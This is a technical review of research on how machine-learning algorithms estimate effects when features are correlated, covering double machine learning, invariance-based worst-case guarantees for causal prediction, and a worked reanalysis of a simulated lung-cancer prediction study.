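Pichler and Hartig measured how strongly such biases affect widely used algorithms. They simulated 1,000 cases with five features. The first and third features each had an effect of 1, the others had none, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3. In one scenario, all features were independent. In the other, the first two had a correlation of 0.9, so an algorithm had to distinguish the first feature, which had an effect, from the second, which had none.

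They fitted ordinary least squares, an elastic net, a random forest of 100 trees, boosted regression trees with 140 trees, and a neural network with three hidden layers of 50 units and no dropout or penalty to each dataset. The paper gives both 100 and 500 as the number of repetitions. The discrepancy matters little because the standard error of a least-squares coefficient in the correlated scenario is only about 0.02 in a single dataset, so any sizeable average error must come from the algorithm.

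With independent features, the random forest underestimated the effects most, the boosted trees and elastic net underestimated them less, and the neural network was almost unbiased. With correlated features, the random forest had the strongest spillover, followed by the elastic net and the boosted trees, while the neural network had almost none. Adding dropout at a rate of 0.3 gave the network biases similar to those of the random forest and elastic net.

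The boosted trees showed slight spillover but none of the greediness that Pichler and Hartig had expected. Single regression trees, especially shallow ones, and a simple version of boosting with trees were greedy. When two correlated features both had effects, these models underestimated the weaker effect more than the stronger one. Since boosted linear models were unbiased, the trees seem to cause the greediness. Pichler and Hartig can only speculate about why the standard software avoids it.

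When the correlation was 0.99, however, the neural network could not separate the features as well as least squares did. Pichler and Hartig suggest that more data might help, but the data already contained enough information, because the standard error of the least-squares estimate is only about 0.07 even at this correlation. Too little training is a more likely explanation. The published settings (32 passes through the data in batches of 100) update the weights 320 times. Pichler and Hartig tracked a network's estimates during training at a correlation of 0.9 and found that it needed far more updates to separate the features than to predict reasonably well.

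They suggest that early stopping may also explain some reports of "simplicity bias", a tendency of neural networks to rely on simple patterns even when this worsens generalisation. If so, longer training would help in some cases, but it would not reduce spillover from dropout or a penalty.

The algorithms may have ranked as they did partly because the simulated outcome was linear. Least squares and elastic net assume a linear relationship, and a neural network can represent one easily, whereas a tree has to approximate it with steps. In a supplementary test, Pichler and Hartig added an interaction between the two correlated features. The network estimated the interaction with less bias than the forest or the boosted trees, but collinearity increased the bias of all three. The regressions did even better, but they were given every product of two features as an input. None of these tests included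 thresholds or other abrupt effects, which might suit trees better.

### Small samples and tuning

With little data, some bias can be worthwhile if it reduces variance enough. Pichler and Hartig therefore ran a second experiment with 100 features and 50, 100 or 600 cases. The features' effects were evenly spaced from 0 to 1. Least squares cannot separately estimate 100 coefficients and an intercept from 50 or 100 cases, so it was a usable reference only with 600.

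All the machine-learning algorithms were biased, and more so in smaller samples. For the feature with an effect of 1, the neural network and the elastic net had the smallest biases, which also fell fastest as the sample grew, and the random forest had the largest. All the algorithms accurately estimated the effect of the feature whose true effect was zero, which Pichler and Hartig consider a strength. But this is weak evidence that the algorithms can separate features, because one that shrinks every effect towards zero would also get this feature right.

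The experiment is more informative about small samples than about collinearity. Pichler and Hartig drew the correlation matrices at random, from a distribution in which the pairwise correlations among 100 features have a standard deviation of only about 0.1. They got similar results when they repeated the experiment with uncorrelated features.

They also used this design to study tuning, the choice of settings such as penalty strength or tree depth. For each algorithm, they tried 1,000 random combinations of settings, each on 20 simulated datasets. They then estimated which combination gave the smallest squared error in the predictions and which gave the smallest in estimating the effect of 1. The table shows some of the best values, first for prediction and then for the effect estimate.

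| Setting | 50 cases | 100 cases | 600 cases | 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest: share of features available at each split | 0.13, 0.14 | 0.47, 0.93 | 0.79, 0.46 | 0.60, 0.95 |
| Boosted trees: learning rate | 0.07, 0.25 | 0.13, 0.33 | 0.25, 0.39 | 0.15, 0.39 |
| Neural network: hidden layers | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Elastic net: penalty strength | 0.286, 0.016 | 0.028, 0.018 | 0.006, 0.009 | 0.006, 0.009 |

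The two goals favour different settings because they weight errors differently. At a correlation of 0.9, in-distribution prediction error weights an error in the joint effect of two features 19 times as heavily as an equally large error in the difference between their effects. A setting that makes the joint effect more precise can therefore improve predictions even if it divides the effect badly. For example, hiding some features at each split in a random forest makes the averaged prediction less variable but also causes spillover. In the tuning experiment, the bias in the effect estimate fell when more features were available at each split. However, the forest's best values in the table are erratic, and the order reverses at 600 cases, which suggests that the search located the optimum only roughly.

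Pichler and Hartig found that models tuned for effect estimation had, on average, lower errors in their effect estimates than models tuned for prediction. They judge the difference to be modest, and small compared with the effect of choosing features causally. Outside a simulation, analysts don't know the true effects and can tune only for prediction error, so a small difference is convenient. But the correlations in their simulations were around 0.1. The difference could well be larger at 0.9, where prediction error depends much less on how a model divides an effect.

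### Double machine learning

Double machine learning handles regularisation bias differently, using flexible algorithms to remove the influence of the confounders and a simple regression to estimate the effect. *Residual-on-Residual Regression as a Tool for Effect Estimation in Observational Data* (2026) describes the basic version in three steps. The first is to predict the outcome from the confounders and keep the residuals, the parts that the prediction misses. The second is to do the same for the feature of interest, and the third is to regress the outcome's residuals on the feature's residuals.

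Suppose a confounder W has variance 1 and a feature X has a correlation of 0.9 with it, where X is 0.9W plus independent variation of variance 0.19. The outcome is X + W plus noise. Given W, the best prediction is 0.9W for X and 1.9W for the outcome. For a case with W = 2, X = 2.3 and an outcome of 4.5, the predictions are 1.8 and 3.8, so the residuals are 0.5 and 0.7. In each case, the outcome's residual equals X's residual plus noise, so regressing the outcome's residuals on X's residuals over many cases gives a slope of 1, the true effect of X. Regressing the outcome on X alone would give a slope of 1.9.

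If every step is an ordinary linear regression, the result equals the coefficient on X in a multiple regression (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026, *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*). The method helps when the confounders have complicated effects that call for a flexible algorithm. Such an algorithm's predictions will usually be biased. *Covariate Selection for Doubly Robust Double/debiased Machine Learning Estimators for Causal Inference* (2026) derives the bias this causes in a related estimator of average treatment effects. That bias depends on products of the errors in the two prediction models, so it shrinks faster than either error.

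If the algorithm in the example shrinks both predictions by 10%, the estimated effect is 1.045. If it shrinks them by 1%, the estimate is 1.0005, so an error one-tenth as large leaves about one-hundredth of the bias. A simpler method is to estimate W's own effect, subtract it from the outcome and regress the remainder on X. With the same shrinkage, this method gives 1.09 and 1.009, so its bias falls only in proportion to the error.

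Stronger collinearity can cancel this advantage. At a correlation of 0.99, removing the part of X that W predicts leaves little variation in X, and the remaining confounding can easily outweigh it. Shrinking both predictions by 10% now gives an estimate of 1.33, worse than the simpler method's 1.10. Double machine learning therefore needs accurate prediction models, especially when the features are highly correlated.

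Ahrens and colleagues also recommend cross-fitting, which splits the data and computes the residuals in each part with models trained on the other parts. This prevents an algorithm that has fitted noise in its training cases from distorting the estimate. The choice of algorithm still matters. When they reanalysed data on how pay affects the time it takes to fill jobs on an online labour platform, reasonable algorithms gave substantially different estimates. In simulations with linear effects, *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects* (2025) finds that double machine learning can be more sensitive to noise in smaller samples, often because the prediction models underfit.

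Pichler and Hartig fit one model to causally chosen features and compute average conditional effects from it. They consider double machine learning the most similar method. They find their own approach easier to implement and think it may have advantages for some prediction tasks, but they leave a comparison of the two methods' errors to future research. Both approaches require the analyst to know which variables to adjust for. If the analyst mistakes a collider for a confounder, double machine learning removes its influence from the feature and the outcome, as it would for a real confounder. In the earlier collider graph, the estimate would again be 0 instead of 1.

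### Later evidence

Pichler's doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning and Deep Learning in Ecology* (2024), includes the 2023 study with the same results. Most newer work on collinearity examines importance scores, so it is only indirect evidence about effect estimates.

Some research also finds that tree-based methods have trouble with correlated features. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) derives how importance scores should change with collinearity. Simulated linear models match the theory almost perfectly, but random forests do so much less consistently. *Explaining Person-by-Item Responses using Person- and Item-Level Predictors via Random Forests* reports a simulation with 16 predictors of people's answers to test questions. The forests' importance and effect measures generally agreed better with the truth when the correlation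 between predictors was 0.003 than when it was 0.4.

More data may not always solve the problem. In *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models* (2025), importance estimates from XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, usually became unbiased as the training set grew. The exception was in a scenario with several correlated predictors, where the estimate for one feature was still biased with 50,000 training cases.

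Whether algorithms should spread credit among correlated features depends on the purpose. *Machine learning and multi‐omic analysis reveal contrasting recombination landscape*, a study of where the chromosomes of oilseed rape exchange genetic material, compared four algorithms on highly correlated genomic features. Random forests gave the most similar scores to features within a correlated group. They also produced the most stable rankings, with a correlation above 0.97 between the rankings with and without the highly correlated features. This is useful for someone who wants a robust list of predictors, but if the goal is to learn what would happen if one feature changed alone, part of that feature's score could be spillover from the features correlated with it.

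Tabular foundation models are a newer alternative to trees and conventional neural networks. The best known is TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data whose predictions approximate Bayesian inference. According to *TabPFN* (2025), the model can sometimes, without modification, outperform specialised methods at estimating treatment effects that vary between individuals and at predicting under covariate shift, and can sometimes outperform the lasso even when the lasso's assumptions are correct. These results do not show how TabPFN divides an effect between correlated features. A simple, direct test would be to fit it to Pichler and Hartig's simulated data and compute its average conditional effects.

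## The argument for predicting from causes, premise by premise

A better algorithm can reduce spillover, but it still learns only the relationships in its training data, some of which may not hold at deployment. The theoretical case for causal constraints is that an outcome's relationship with its direct causes should hold even when its other relationships change. If several premises are true, a model built on all the direct causes has the smallest possible worst-case error.

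### The worst-case guarantee

The economist Trygve Haavelmo had recognised by 1943 that causal relationships stay the same when other parts of a system change, as Bühlmann (2018) recounts in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*. Peters and colleagues proved that direct causes are invariant in linear models and used this invariance to search for causes in data from several domains.

Other researchers turned invariance into a statement about prediction error. Nastl and Hardt take their version from Meinshausen (2018), *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View*, while Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, credit a theorem by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues. For squared error, it reads:

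$$f_{\text{cause}} \in \arg\min_{f}\ \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} E_Q\left[(Y - f(X))^2\right], \qquad f_{\text{cause}}(x) = E[Y \mid X_{\text{pa}} = x_{\text{pa}}]$$

Here *Y* is the outcome, *X* is the full list of features and *f* is any rule for predicting *Y* from *X*. *Q* is one possible deployment distribution, and 𝒬 contains every distribution that interventions of any size on the features could produce. *E*_Q is the average over cases drawn from *Q*. The supremum (sup) is the rule's largest error across 𝒬, and arg min selects the rules that minimize this error. One such rule is *f*_cause, which predicts the average outcome given the direct causes *X*_pa and ignores the other features.

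In any deployment, an intervention could leave the causes alone and set every other feature at random. Those features would then carry no information about the outcome, so no rule could beat *f*_cause. The error of *f*_cause would be the same as before the intervention, because it depends only on the causes. Every other rule therefore has a worst-case error at least as high as that of *f*_cause.

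Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) note in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* that if the outcome is a function of its causes plus independent noise, the error of *f*_cause equals the noise variance in every deployment. Someone who knows the causes also needs only one training domain, as Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022) prove for a broad class of models and loss functions in *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations*. Methods that have to discover the causes through invariance generally need several.

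A worst-case guarantee does not ensure lower error in any particular deployment. Two rules can have their worst errors in different deployments, and a rule with a terrible worst case may still predict better in the one that occurs. Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out that, in the training domain, the causal coefficients can never predict better than least squares fitted to all features and may do much worse.

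### When one feature is a consequence of the outcome

Suppose a feature X1 with variance 1 causes Y, and Y affects another feature, X2:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_2 = kY + \text{noise}$$

Both noise terms have variance 1, and *k* is 1 in training. X1 could be exposure to a toxin, Y the severity of the resulting illness, and X2 a laboratory reading. A new instrument might change *k*.

In training, Y equals its cause, X1, plus noise, and X2 equals Y plus noise. The two noise terms are independent, and each has variance 1. A model that uses both features therefore predicts Y as their average, (X1 + X2)/2, and has a mean squared error of 0.5. A model that uses only X1 predicts that Y equals X1 and has a mean squared error of 1.

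If *k* changes at deployment, the cause-only model still has an error of 1. The full model now misses by

$$\frac{1-k}{2}\,X_1 + \left(1 - \frac{k}{2}\right)(\text{noise in } Y) - \frac{1}{2}(\text{noise in } X_2)$$

The three parts are independent and each variable in them has variance 1, so the mean squared error is

$$\frac{(1-k)^2}{4} + \left(1 - \frac{k}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{4}$$

| *k* at deployment | Correlation of X1 and X2 | Error of the full model | Error of the cause-only model |
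|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.58 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.38 | 0.34 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (as in training) | 0.58 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 2.62 | 0.68 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 3.5 | 1 |

The cause-only model predicts better than the full model only if *k* is below 0.38 or above 2.62. At *k* = 1.5, the full model predicts even better than it did in training, because X2 then reflects Y more strongly relative to its noise.

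The guarantee favours the cause-only model because it covers every value of *k*. Over that unlimited range, the full model's error has no upper limit, nor does that of any other linear rule that gives X2 some weight. But if *k* is known to stay between 0.5 and 1.5, the full model's largest error is 0.875, so it has the better worst case too. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about linear models in general, that a rule other than the causal one can be optimal when interventions have bounded strength. Rothenhäusler and colleagues developed anchor regression for such limited shifts.

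### The same correlation, different winners

The size of a collinearity shift is a poor guide to how much the full model's error increases. The correlation between X1 and X2 is 0.58 in training, falls to 0.34 at the lower break-even point, and rises only to 0.68 at the upper one. At *k* = 4, the correlation is just 0.12 above its training value, but the full model's error is seven times as high as in training.

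Even the exact correlation at deployment does not determine which model predicts better. The next table shows three changes that each lower the correlation from 0.58 to 0.40.

| Change at deployment | Error of the full model | Error of the cause-only model |
|---|---|---|
| The variance of X1 falls to 0.38 | 0.5 | 1 |
| *k* falls to 0.49 | 0.89 | 1 |
| The noise variance of X2 rises to 4.25 | 1.31 | 1 |

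The change in X1's variance is a pure covariate shift, while the other two changes are concept shifts for the full model. The cause-only model predicts better than the full model only when X2 becomes much noisier.

Suppose instead that X2 is a second cause, and Y = X1 + X2 + noise. The best prediction is still X1 + X2, with an error of 1, however the correlation between the causes changes. A causal constraint would keep both features, and dropping X2 would make predictions worse because it leaves out a cause. The correlation matrix alone is therefore not enough to determine which model will predict better, because that depends on which mechanism changed and by how much.

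### The data include every direct cause

This premise often fails because some causes are hard to measure or nobody thought to record them. If a missing cause shifts, the relationship between the recorded causes and the outcome may change. A feature that doesn't cause the outcome may then best protect the model's predictions against the shift.

*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* gives an example in which the outcome is the sum of a recorded cause, an unrecorded cause and noise. A second recorded feature, a proxy for the unrecorded cause, equals the unrecorded cause minus the recorded one, plus noise. All the independent variables have variance 1. Trained on data without shifts, a model that uses only the recorded cause has an error of 2, and a model that also uses the proxy has an error of 1.5.

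If the average of the unrecorded cause rises by 2, the error becomes 6 for the model without the proxy and 2.5 for the model with it. The proxy now helps more because it reflects part of the rise. If the proxy instead becomes noisier, its advantage shrinks, and the model without it predicts better once the added noise has a variance above 2.

A defender of causal prediction can answer that the guarantee still holds with some hidden variables. Christiansen and colleagues find that, even with hidden confounders, the true causal function minimizes the worst-case error over all interventions on the features. When interventions are large enough, the error from a wrong coefficient outweighs any predictive accuracy gained from the confounding. However, ordinary regression does not estimate the causal function when there is hidden confounding. The analyst needs something else, such as an instrument,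 which is an outside influence on a feature that affects the outcome only through that feature.

The causal function can also be a poor predictor under hidden confounding. In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, a hidden variable H raises both the feature X and the outcome, and the causal coefficient of X is 1. Least squares gives 1.67, because X also carries information about H. If someone shifts X by an amount *t*, the expected errors are:

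- 5 for the causal coefficient
- 3.22 + 0.44*t*² for least squares

The causal coefficient predicts better only when the shift exceeds 2, which is more than one standard deviation of X in training. If H itself shifts by *t*, the error is 5 + 4*t*² for the causal coefficient and 3.22 + 1.78*t*² for the other, so the causal coefficient predicts worse however large the shift is.

### The mechanism behind the outcome stays the same

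US states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, so two households with the same income and size may get different outcomes in different states. A model trained in one state can include every relevant household attribute and still be wrong in another. Choosing different household features can't fix this, because the mechanism that turns those attributes into benefits differs between states.

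One answer is to record the eligibility rule and treat it as another cause, so that the mechanism including the rule is the same everywhere. This can work only if the training data include states with different rules, because otherwise the model cannot learn the rule's effect.

Peters and colleagues think that analysts can often verify that nobody intervened on the outcome. That is plausible in the gene-knockout experiments they analysed, where the experimenters know which gene they disabled. It is harder when the domains are hospitals, states or decades, because these differ in many ways that no one has fully listed.

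### Deployment differs only by interventions on features

Large interventions on features are realistic when people respond to a model. Kühne and colleagues describe an insurer that predicts claims from a car's safety features and its colour. Both correlate with claims, but only the safety features affect them. Customers who learn how the insurer sets premiums can choose a different colour, which lowers their predicted risk but not their actual risk. They have a reason to keep doing this until colour no longer helps predict claims.

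In simulations of such responses, Kühne and colleagues found that a model using all variables predicted well when the interventions were weak. As the interventions grew stronger, its error rose sharply, while the error of a model using only the direct causes stayed nearly constant.

Many shifts leave some consequences of the outcome alone, however. For these cases Kühne and colleagues recommend a larger invariant set, the stable blanket. It contains:

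- the direct causes of the outcome
- the direct effects of the outcome that nobody can manipulate, either directly or by manipulating another effect of the outcome
- the other direct causes of those effects

Under any of the allowed interventions, a model that uses this set provably never has a higher expected error than one that uses the direct causes alone. Using only the direct causes is therefore the safe choice only for someone who has no idea which features will change.

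Kühne and colleagues also tested the idea on a real device, a light tunnel with sensors at three positions, where models predicted a binary outcome derived from an infrared reading at the first position. An opponent tried to lower the average prediction by choosing among up to 49 settings of the sensors at the third position. It could lower the average substantially only for the model that used all variables, which was also the least accurate model under strong interventions. But the most accurate models used the untouched sensors at the second position as well as the light source, which causes the readings. Kühne and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured influence, such as background light, affects all the sensors. If so, the readings at the second position carry information that the source settings lack.

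A model restricted to causes can lose much of the information used in medical diagnosis, because symptoms and test results are effects of disease. In *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024) discuss left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle. A high body mass index (BMI) can cause it, and both the condition and BMI affect an electrocardiogram (ECG). If only the distribution of BMI changes, the probability of the disease given the ECG changes too, but its probability given both the ECG and BMI stays the same.

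In one of their simulations of this structure, the model without the cause did worse than guessing after a strong shift, while the model with both features performed as well as before. But including an extra variable can make the model less robust if that variable merely correlates with the disease through some third factor.

Strong interventions on one feature also don't always destroy the information in another. Imagine a test for a disease that is always right on one setting and wrong 10% of the time on another. Half the patients have the disease, and the data include none of its causes. A causal model then predicts 0.5 for everyone, for an average squared error of 0.25. A model that uses the test result and the setting never has an average squared error above 0.09, even if someone changes how the setting is chosen. Kühne and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that a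 causal model can fail to be worst-case optimal when interventions cannot target every feature that matters.

### The model estimates the function well

The guarantee applies to the true average outcome given the causes, but an analyst has only an estimate of it. Suppose the outcome is the square of its single cause, and the cause ranges evenly from 0 to 1 in training. The best-fitting straight line has a mean squared error of less than 0.006 over that range. When the cause equals 3, the line predicts about 2.8, but the true value is 9. Every other premise holds, since the cause is measured, the mechanism is the same and only the cause's value has changed.

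More data from the same range might reveal the curvature but could not show that it continues up to 3. Christiansen and colleagues prove that prediction beyond the training range requires strong assumptions about the shape of the function. Their own method assumes that the function continues in a straight line. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, avoid such assumptions by requiring that the training domains together cover the whole range of the causal factors, which a few domains may well not do.

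This premise is somewhat in tension with the previous one. Causal models have their clearest advantage under large interventions, but the estimated function is least reliable when the causes move far from their usual values. The case for causal prediction is therefore strongest when other features change a lot but the causes stay within familiar ranges, as when customers change their cars' colours but not their safety features.

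### Hidden confounding as a reason to add features

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, argue that models that use all features often do well under shift because of hidden confounding. They assume that a hidden variable U affects both the features and the outcome, and that its distribution differs between domains. An extra feature that reflects U can then be useful even if it has no effect on the outcome.

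A case of Simpson's paradox illustrates this. Within each domain, the outcome rises with the feature X, but a regression on the combined data finds that it falls, because U differs between domains. Adding summaries of each domain's X values, such as the mean and quantiles, recovers the positive relationship. Adding a proxy for U further improves predictions in new domains.

Their theory uses mutual information, written *I*(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let *E* be the domain, φ(X) the features as the model represents them, and Ŷ the model's prediction. When U is a hidden confounder and the features either all cause the outcome or are all effects of it, their central proposition is that

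$$I(Y; \hat{Y}) = I(\phi(X); Y \mid E) - I(\phi(X); Y \mid \hat{Y})$$

The term on the left is the information the prediction carries about the outcome. The next is the information the features carry within domains, and the last is the part of the features' information that is missing from the prediction. Reddy and colleagues conclude that models should learn domain-specific relationships because invariant ones are not enough.

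The equation does not hold in general under these assumptions, because it requires the features to carry as much information about the outcome in the combined data as within domains. Suppose U is constant within each domain and has variance 1 across domains, X is U plus noise, and Y is 0.1X plus U plus noise, with noise variances of 1. The correlation between X and Y is then 0.57 in the combined data but only 0.10 within a domain, so X carries about 40 times as much information about Y in the combined data. The proof wrongly assumes that conditioning on a variable strengthens a dependence whenever it opens a path in the causal graph.

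Another proposition more directly supports adding features that are neither causes nor effects of the outcome but still carry information about it, given the domain and the other features. By definition, adding them increases the information available within domains. Reddy and colleagues also state that it reduces concept shift, which they measure as *I*(Y; E | X), the information that the domain adds about the outcome once the features are known. This is plausible for a good proxy, because the domain adds less information about the outcome when the features already provide information about U.

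The experiments offer mixed support. In synthetic data with a known hidden confounder, error fell as Reddy and colleagues added more proxies for it. They also measured shifts in eight real tabular datasets and found every type of shift in all of them, which they take as a sign of hidden confounding. But a change in the outcome's mechanism, such as a new eligibility rule, could produce the same pattern.

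Their estimates of concept shift also cannot be right. Seven of the eight are around 2, but information about a yes-or-no outcome cannot exceed 1 bit. For hospital readmission, they report 2.03, while their other three measurements imply about 0.08.

Reddy and colleagues also compared three sets of features from Nastl and Hardt's study: clear causes, clear and possible causes together, and all features. The table shows the average accuracy in new domains, as a percentage, for each of the five methods they tested.

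| Method | Clear causes | Clear and possible causes | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

The last three methods use training objectives designed for robustness across domains. For four of the five methods, nearly all the improvement came from adding possible causes, and three did slightly worse with all features than with the middle set. This fits the idea that the clear causes leave out a lot of relevant information. It is weaker evidence that proxies help, because some of the added features may be real causes.

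The worst-case guarantee assumes that every cause is recorded and that interventions can disrupt any feature. Reddy and colleagues' argument from hidden confounding instead assumes that an unrecorded cause shifts but its links to the recorded features stay the same. Extra features then improve predictions because they measure what changed. If researchers reword a survey question that served as a proxy for that cause, or a hospital replaces an instrument used to measure a feature, those links change too, and the same features can make predictions worse.

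## A simulated test: lung cancer prediction moved from an observational study to a trial

Pichler and Hartig claim that causally constrained models predict better when feature correlations change. They support this with a simulation in which models learn to predict lung cancer from an observational study and then predict it in a randomised controlled trial. The constrained models predict better in the trial. However, the trial also changes how one feature relates to cancer, and a linear version of the simulation suggests that the constrained models would not have predicted better without that change.

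### The two models and the two tests

In the simulated population, smoking and diet both affect lung cancer. Financial constraints, which the data don't record, affect both smoking and diet and so make them correlated. Smoking and lung cancer both affect lung volume, which makes it a collider.

Pichler and Hartig trained a random forest, boosted regression trees and a neural network, each with two sets of features. The full models used smoking, diet and lung volume, and the constrained models used only smoking and diet. Leaving out lung volume avoids collider bias, and keeping diet blocks the back-door path from smoking through financial constraints and diet to cancer. Smoking and diet are also the only direct causes of cancer in this graph, so both meanings of "causally constrained" give the same set of features.

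Pichler and Hartig tested the models first on another observational study from the same distribution, then on the trial, where lung volume and financial constraints no longer correlate with the treatment. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains. The full model did slightly better in the observational study, and the constrained model did better in the trial. Pichler and Hartig chart the results without printing the values, and say only which model did better.

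They attribute the reversal to collider bias. Including lung volume in the model distorts the estimated effect of smoking. This does not hurt predictions while lung volume keeps its usual relationship with smoking and cancer, but it leads to wrong predictions in the trial.

### A linear version with numbers

The drawing of the graph in Pichler's thesis gives six coefficients for the observational study: −3, −2, 2, −1, −1.5 and −0.5. Only 2 and −1 remain in the trial. These are presumably the effects of smoking and diet on cancer, since the trial removes the influence of financial constraints and the arrows into lung volume. One plausible reading of the other four is that financial constraints have effects of −3 and −2 on smoking and diet, in one order or the other, while smoking and cancer have effects of −1.5 and −0.5 on lung volume. The calculations below use this reading and assume that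 all noise has variance 1. With smoking *S*, diet *D*, cancer *C* and lung volume *V*, the equations are

$$C = 2S - D + \text{noise}, \qquad V = -1.5S - 0.5C + \text{noise}$$

Someone who knows only a person's smoking and diet would predict 2*S* − *D* for cancer, and therefore −2.5*S* + 0.5*D* for lung volume. If the person's lung volume is one unit below that, the cancer value is probably higher than predicted, by 0.4 on average. With unlimited data, the two models therefore become

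$$\hat C_{\text{full}} = S - 0.8D - 0.4V, \qquad \hat C_{\text{constrained}} = 2S - D$$

The full model's coefficient on smoking is half the true effect, because low lung volume already partly indicates how much the person smokes. In the observational study, this model has a mean squared error of 0.8, against 1 for the constrained model. The gap in R² is small, at 0.96 against 0.95 if the −3 belongs to smoking, or 0.89 against 0.86 if it belongs to diet.

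In the trial, suppose lung volume varies at random around zero with variance 1, and smoking and diet are independent with variance 1. The constrained model's error is still 1. The full model's error rises to 2.2, which consists of:

- 1 from the noise in cancer
- 1 from the wrong coefficient on smoking
- 0.04 from the wrong coefficient on diet
- 0.16 from the weight on lung volume, which is now uninformative

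The R² values are 0.83 for the constrained model and 0.63 for the full model. These figures reproduce the order Pichler and Hartig found and support the explanation that the full model predicts worse mainly because of the distorted smoking effect.

The order does not depend on this reading of the drawing. There are 12 ways to assign two of the four remaining coefficients to the arrows into lung volume, and across them the full model's error in the trial ranges from 2.2 to 9.6. The error would be higher if treatment also improved lung volume on average. For example, an improvement of 2 units, less than one standard deviation in the observational study, would make the full model's predictions too low by 0.8 on average and add 0.64 to its error.

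### The random forest

Pichler and Hartig report that the random forest was worse than the neural network and boosted trees at separating smoking from diet, because of spillover, and that the other two algorithms generally predicted better in the trial. Among the full models, however, the forest had the lowest error in the trial. They think the spillover probably offset some of the collider bias by chance.

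The linear version shows how that could happen. A forest can't use lung volume at some of its splits. In a comparable linear ensemble, half the models use all three features and half use only smoking and diet. The ensemble's average prediction is 1.5*S* − 0.9*D* − 0.2*V*, with an error of 0.85 in the observational study and 1.3 in the trial. Leaving lung volume out of half the models removes three quarters of the excess error in the trial and adds only a little error in the observational study.

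But a forest also hides smoking, which has the opposite effect. If smoking and diet have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.85, a model that has only diet and lung volume gives lung volume a coefficient of −0.63 instead of −0.4, and does far worse in the trial. Whether hiding features helps overall depends on which effect is larger, so the forest's result is no reason to expect spillover to protect models in general.

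### Separating the two changes

The trial makes smoking and diet uncorrelated, which is a covariate shift for both models. It also stops lung volume from responding to smoking and cancer, which is a concept shift for the full model. Pichler and Hartig compared a setting with neither change to one with both, so their results cannot show how much each change contributed.

Testing the same fitted models under four conditions would separate the effects of the two changes. The conditions would change neither factor, only the smoking–diet correlation, only the behaviour of lung volume, or both. Smoking and diet should keep the same variances in all four. Otherwise, removing the influence of financial constraints would introduce a third change by making both features less variable as well as uncorrelated.

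The table gives the theory's predictions for the linear version, calculated for correctly specified models with unlimited data rather than taken from simulations. Smoking and diet have variance 1 in every cell, and their correlation is either 0.85, as the thesis coefficients imply, or 0. The collinearity shift is the average absolute change across the three pairs of features.

| Change at deployment | Collinearity shift | Predicted error, full model | Predicted error, constrained model |
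|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Smoking and diet become uncorrelated | 0.58 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Lung volume varies at random | 0.52 | 1.86 | 1 |
| Both | 0.80 | 2.20 | 1 |

When only the smoking–diet correlation changes, the full model should keep its whole advantage, because lung volume still depends on smoking and cancer in the same way and remains just as informative. The collinearity shift is large, and it reverses the correlation between lung volume and diet, from −0.69 to 0.18. When only lung volume changes, the measured shift is slightly smaller, but the full model's error more than doubles.

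Once lung volume has changed, removing the correlation between smoking and diet does raise the full model's error, from 1.86 to 2.20, because the model's errors on smoking and diet partly cancelled while the two features rose and fell together. If smoking and diet had been negatively correlated in training, removing the correlation would have reduced the error.

Real algorithms could depart from these predictions, and a departure would be most interesting in the second cell. Spillover between smoking and diet could make a constrained random forest predict worse after a pure collinearity shift, even though both of its features are causes. A full model's predictions could worsen more, since it can also spread effects to a third correlated feature, or less, since lung volume still helps it predict. The theory doesn't determine which, so running the three algorithms in this cell would directly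 test whether causal constraints protect against changes in feature correlations alone.

### Treating patients or selecting them

Pichler and Hartig describe the trial in two ways that imply different results. In one place they say the researchers controlled lung volume and financial constraints when selecting participants, and in another they say patients receive financial support and treatment for lung volume. The drawing fits the second description because it omits the arrows into lung volume, which an intervention would remove.

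Selecting participants by lung volume would leave those arrows in place. Among people with the same lung volume, smoking and cancer would still have the relationship that the full model learned from the observational study, including the association that the collider creates. If a trial enrolled only people with average lung volume and did nothing to change it, the full model's error would remain 0.8 in the linear version, and the constrained model's would be about 0.96. Someone moving a model from an observational study to a real trial would therefore need to know whether the trial changes a feature or only uses it to select participants.

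Even a treatment may be too weak to make the constrained model predict better than the full model. Suppose smoking and diet are uncorrelated, and the treatment weakens the effects of smoking and cancer on lung volume by the same proportion. The full model still predicts better if the reduction is less than about 31%. The simulated trial removes those effects completely, which favours the constrained model more than anything except reversing them.

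### Evidence beyond this simulation

The simulation shows that the model with the best in-distribution accuracy is not always the best at deployment. It provides little evidence of how often a causal constraint helps, because Pichler and Hartig chose both the feature to leave out of the constrained model and the mechanism to disrupt, and they disrupted the mechanism behind the omitted feature.

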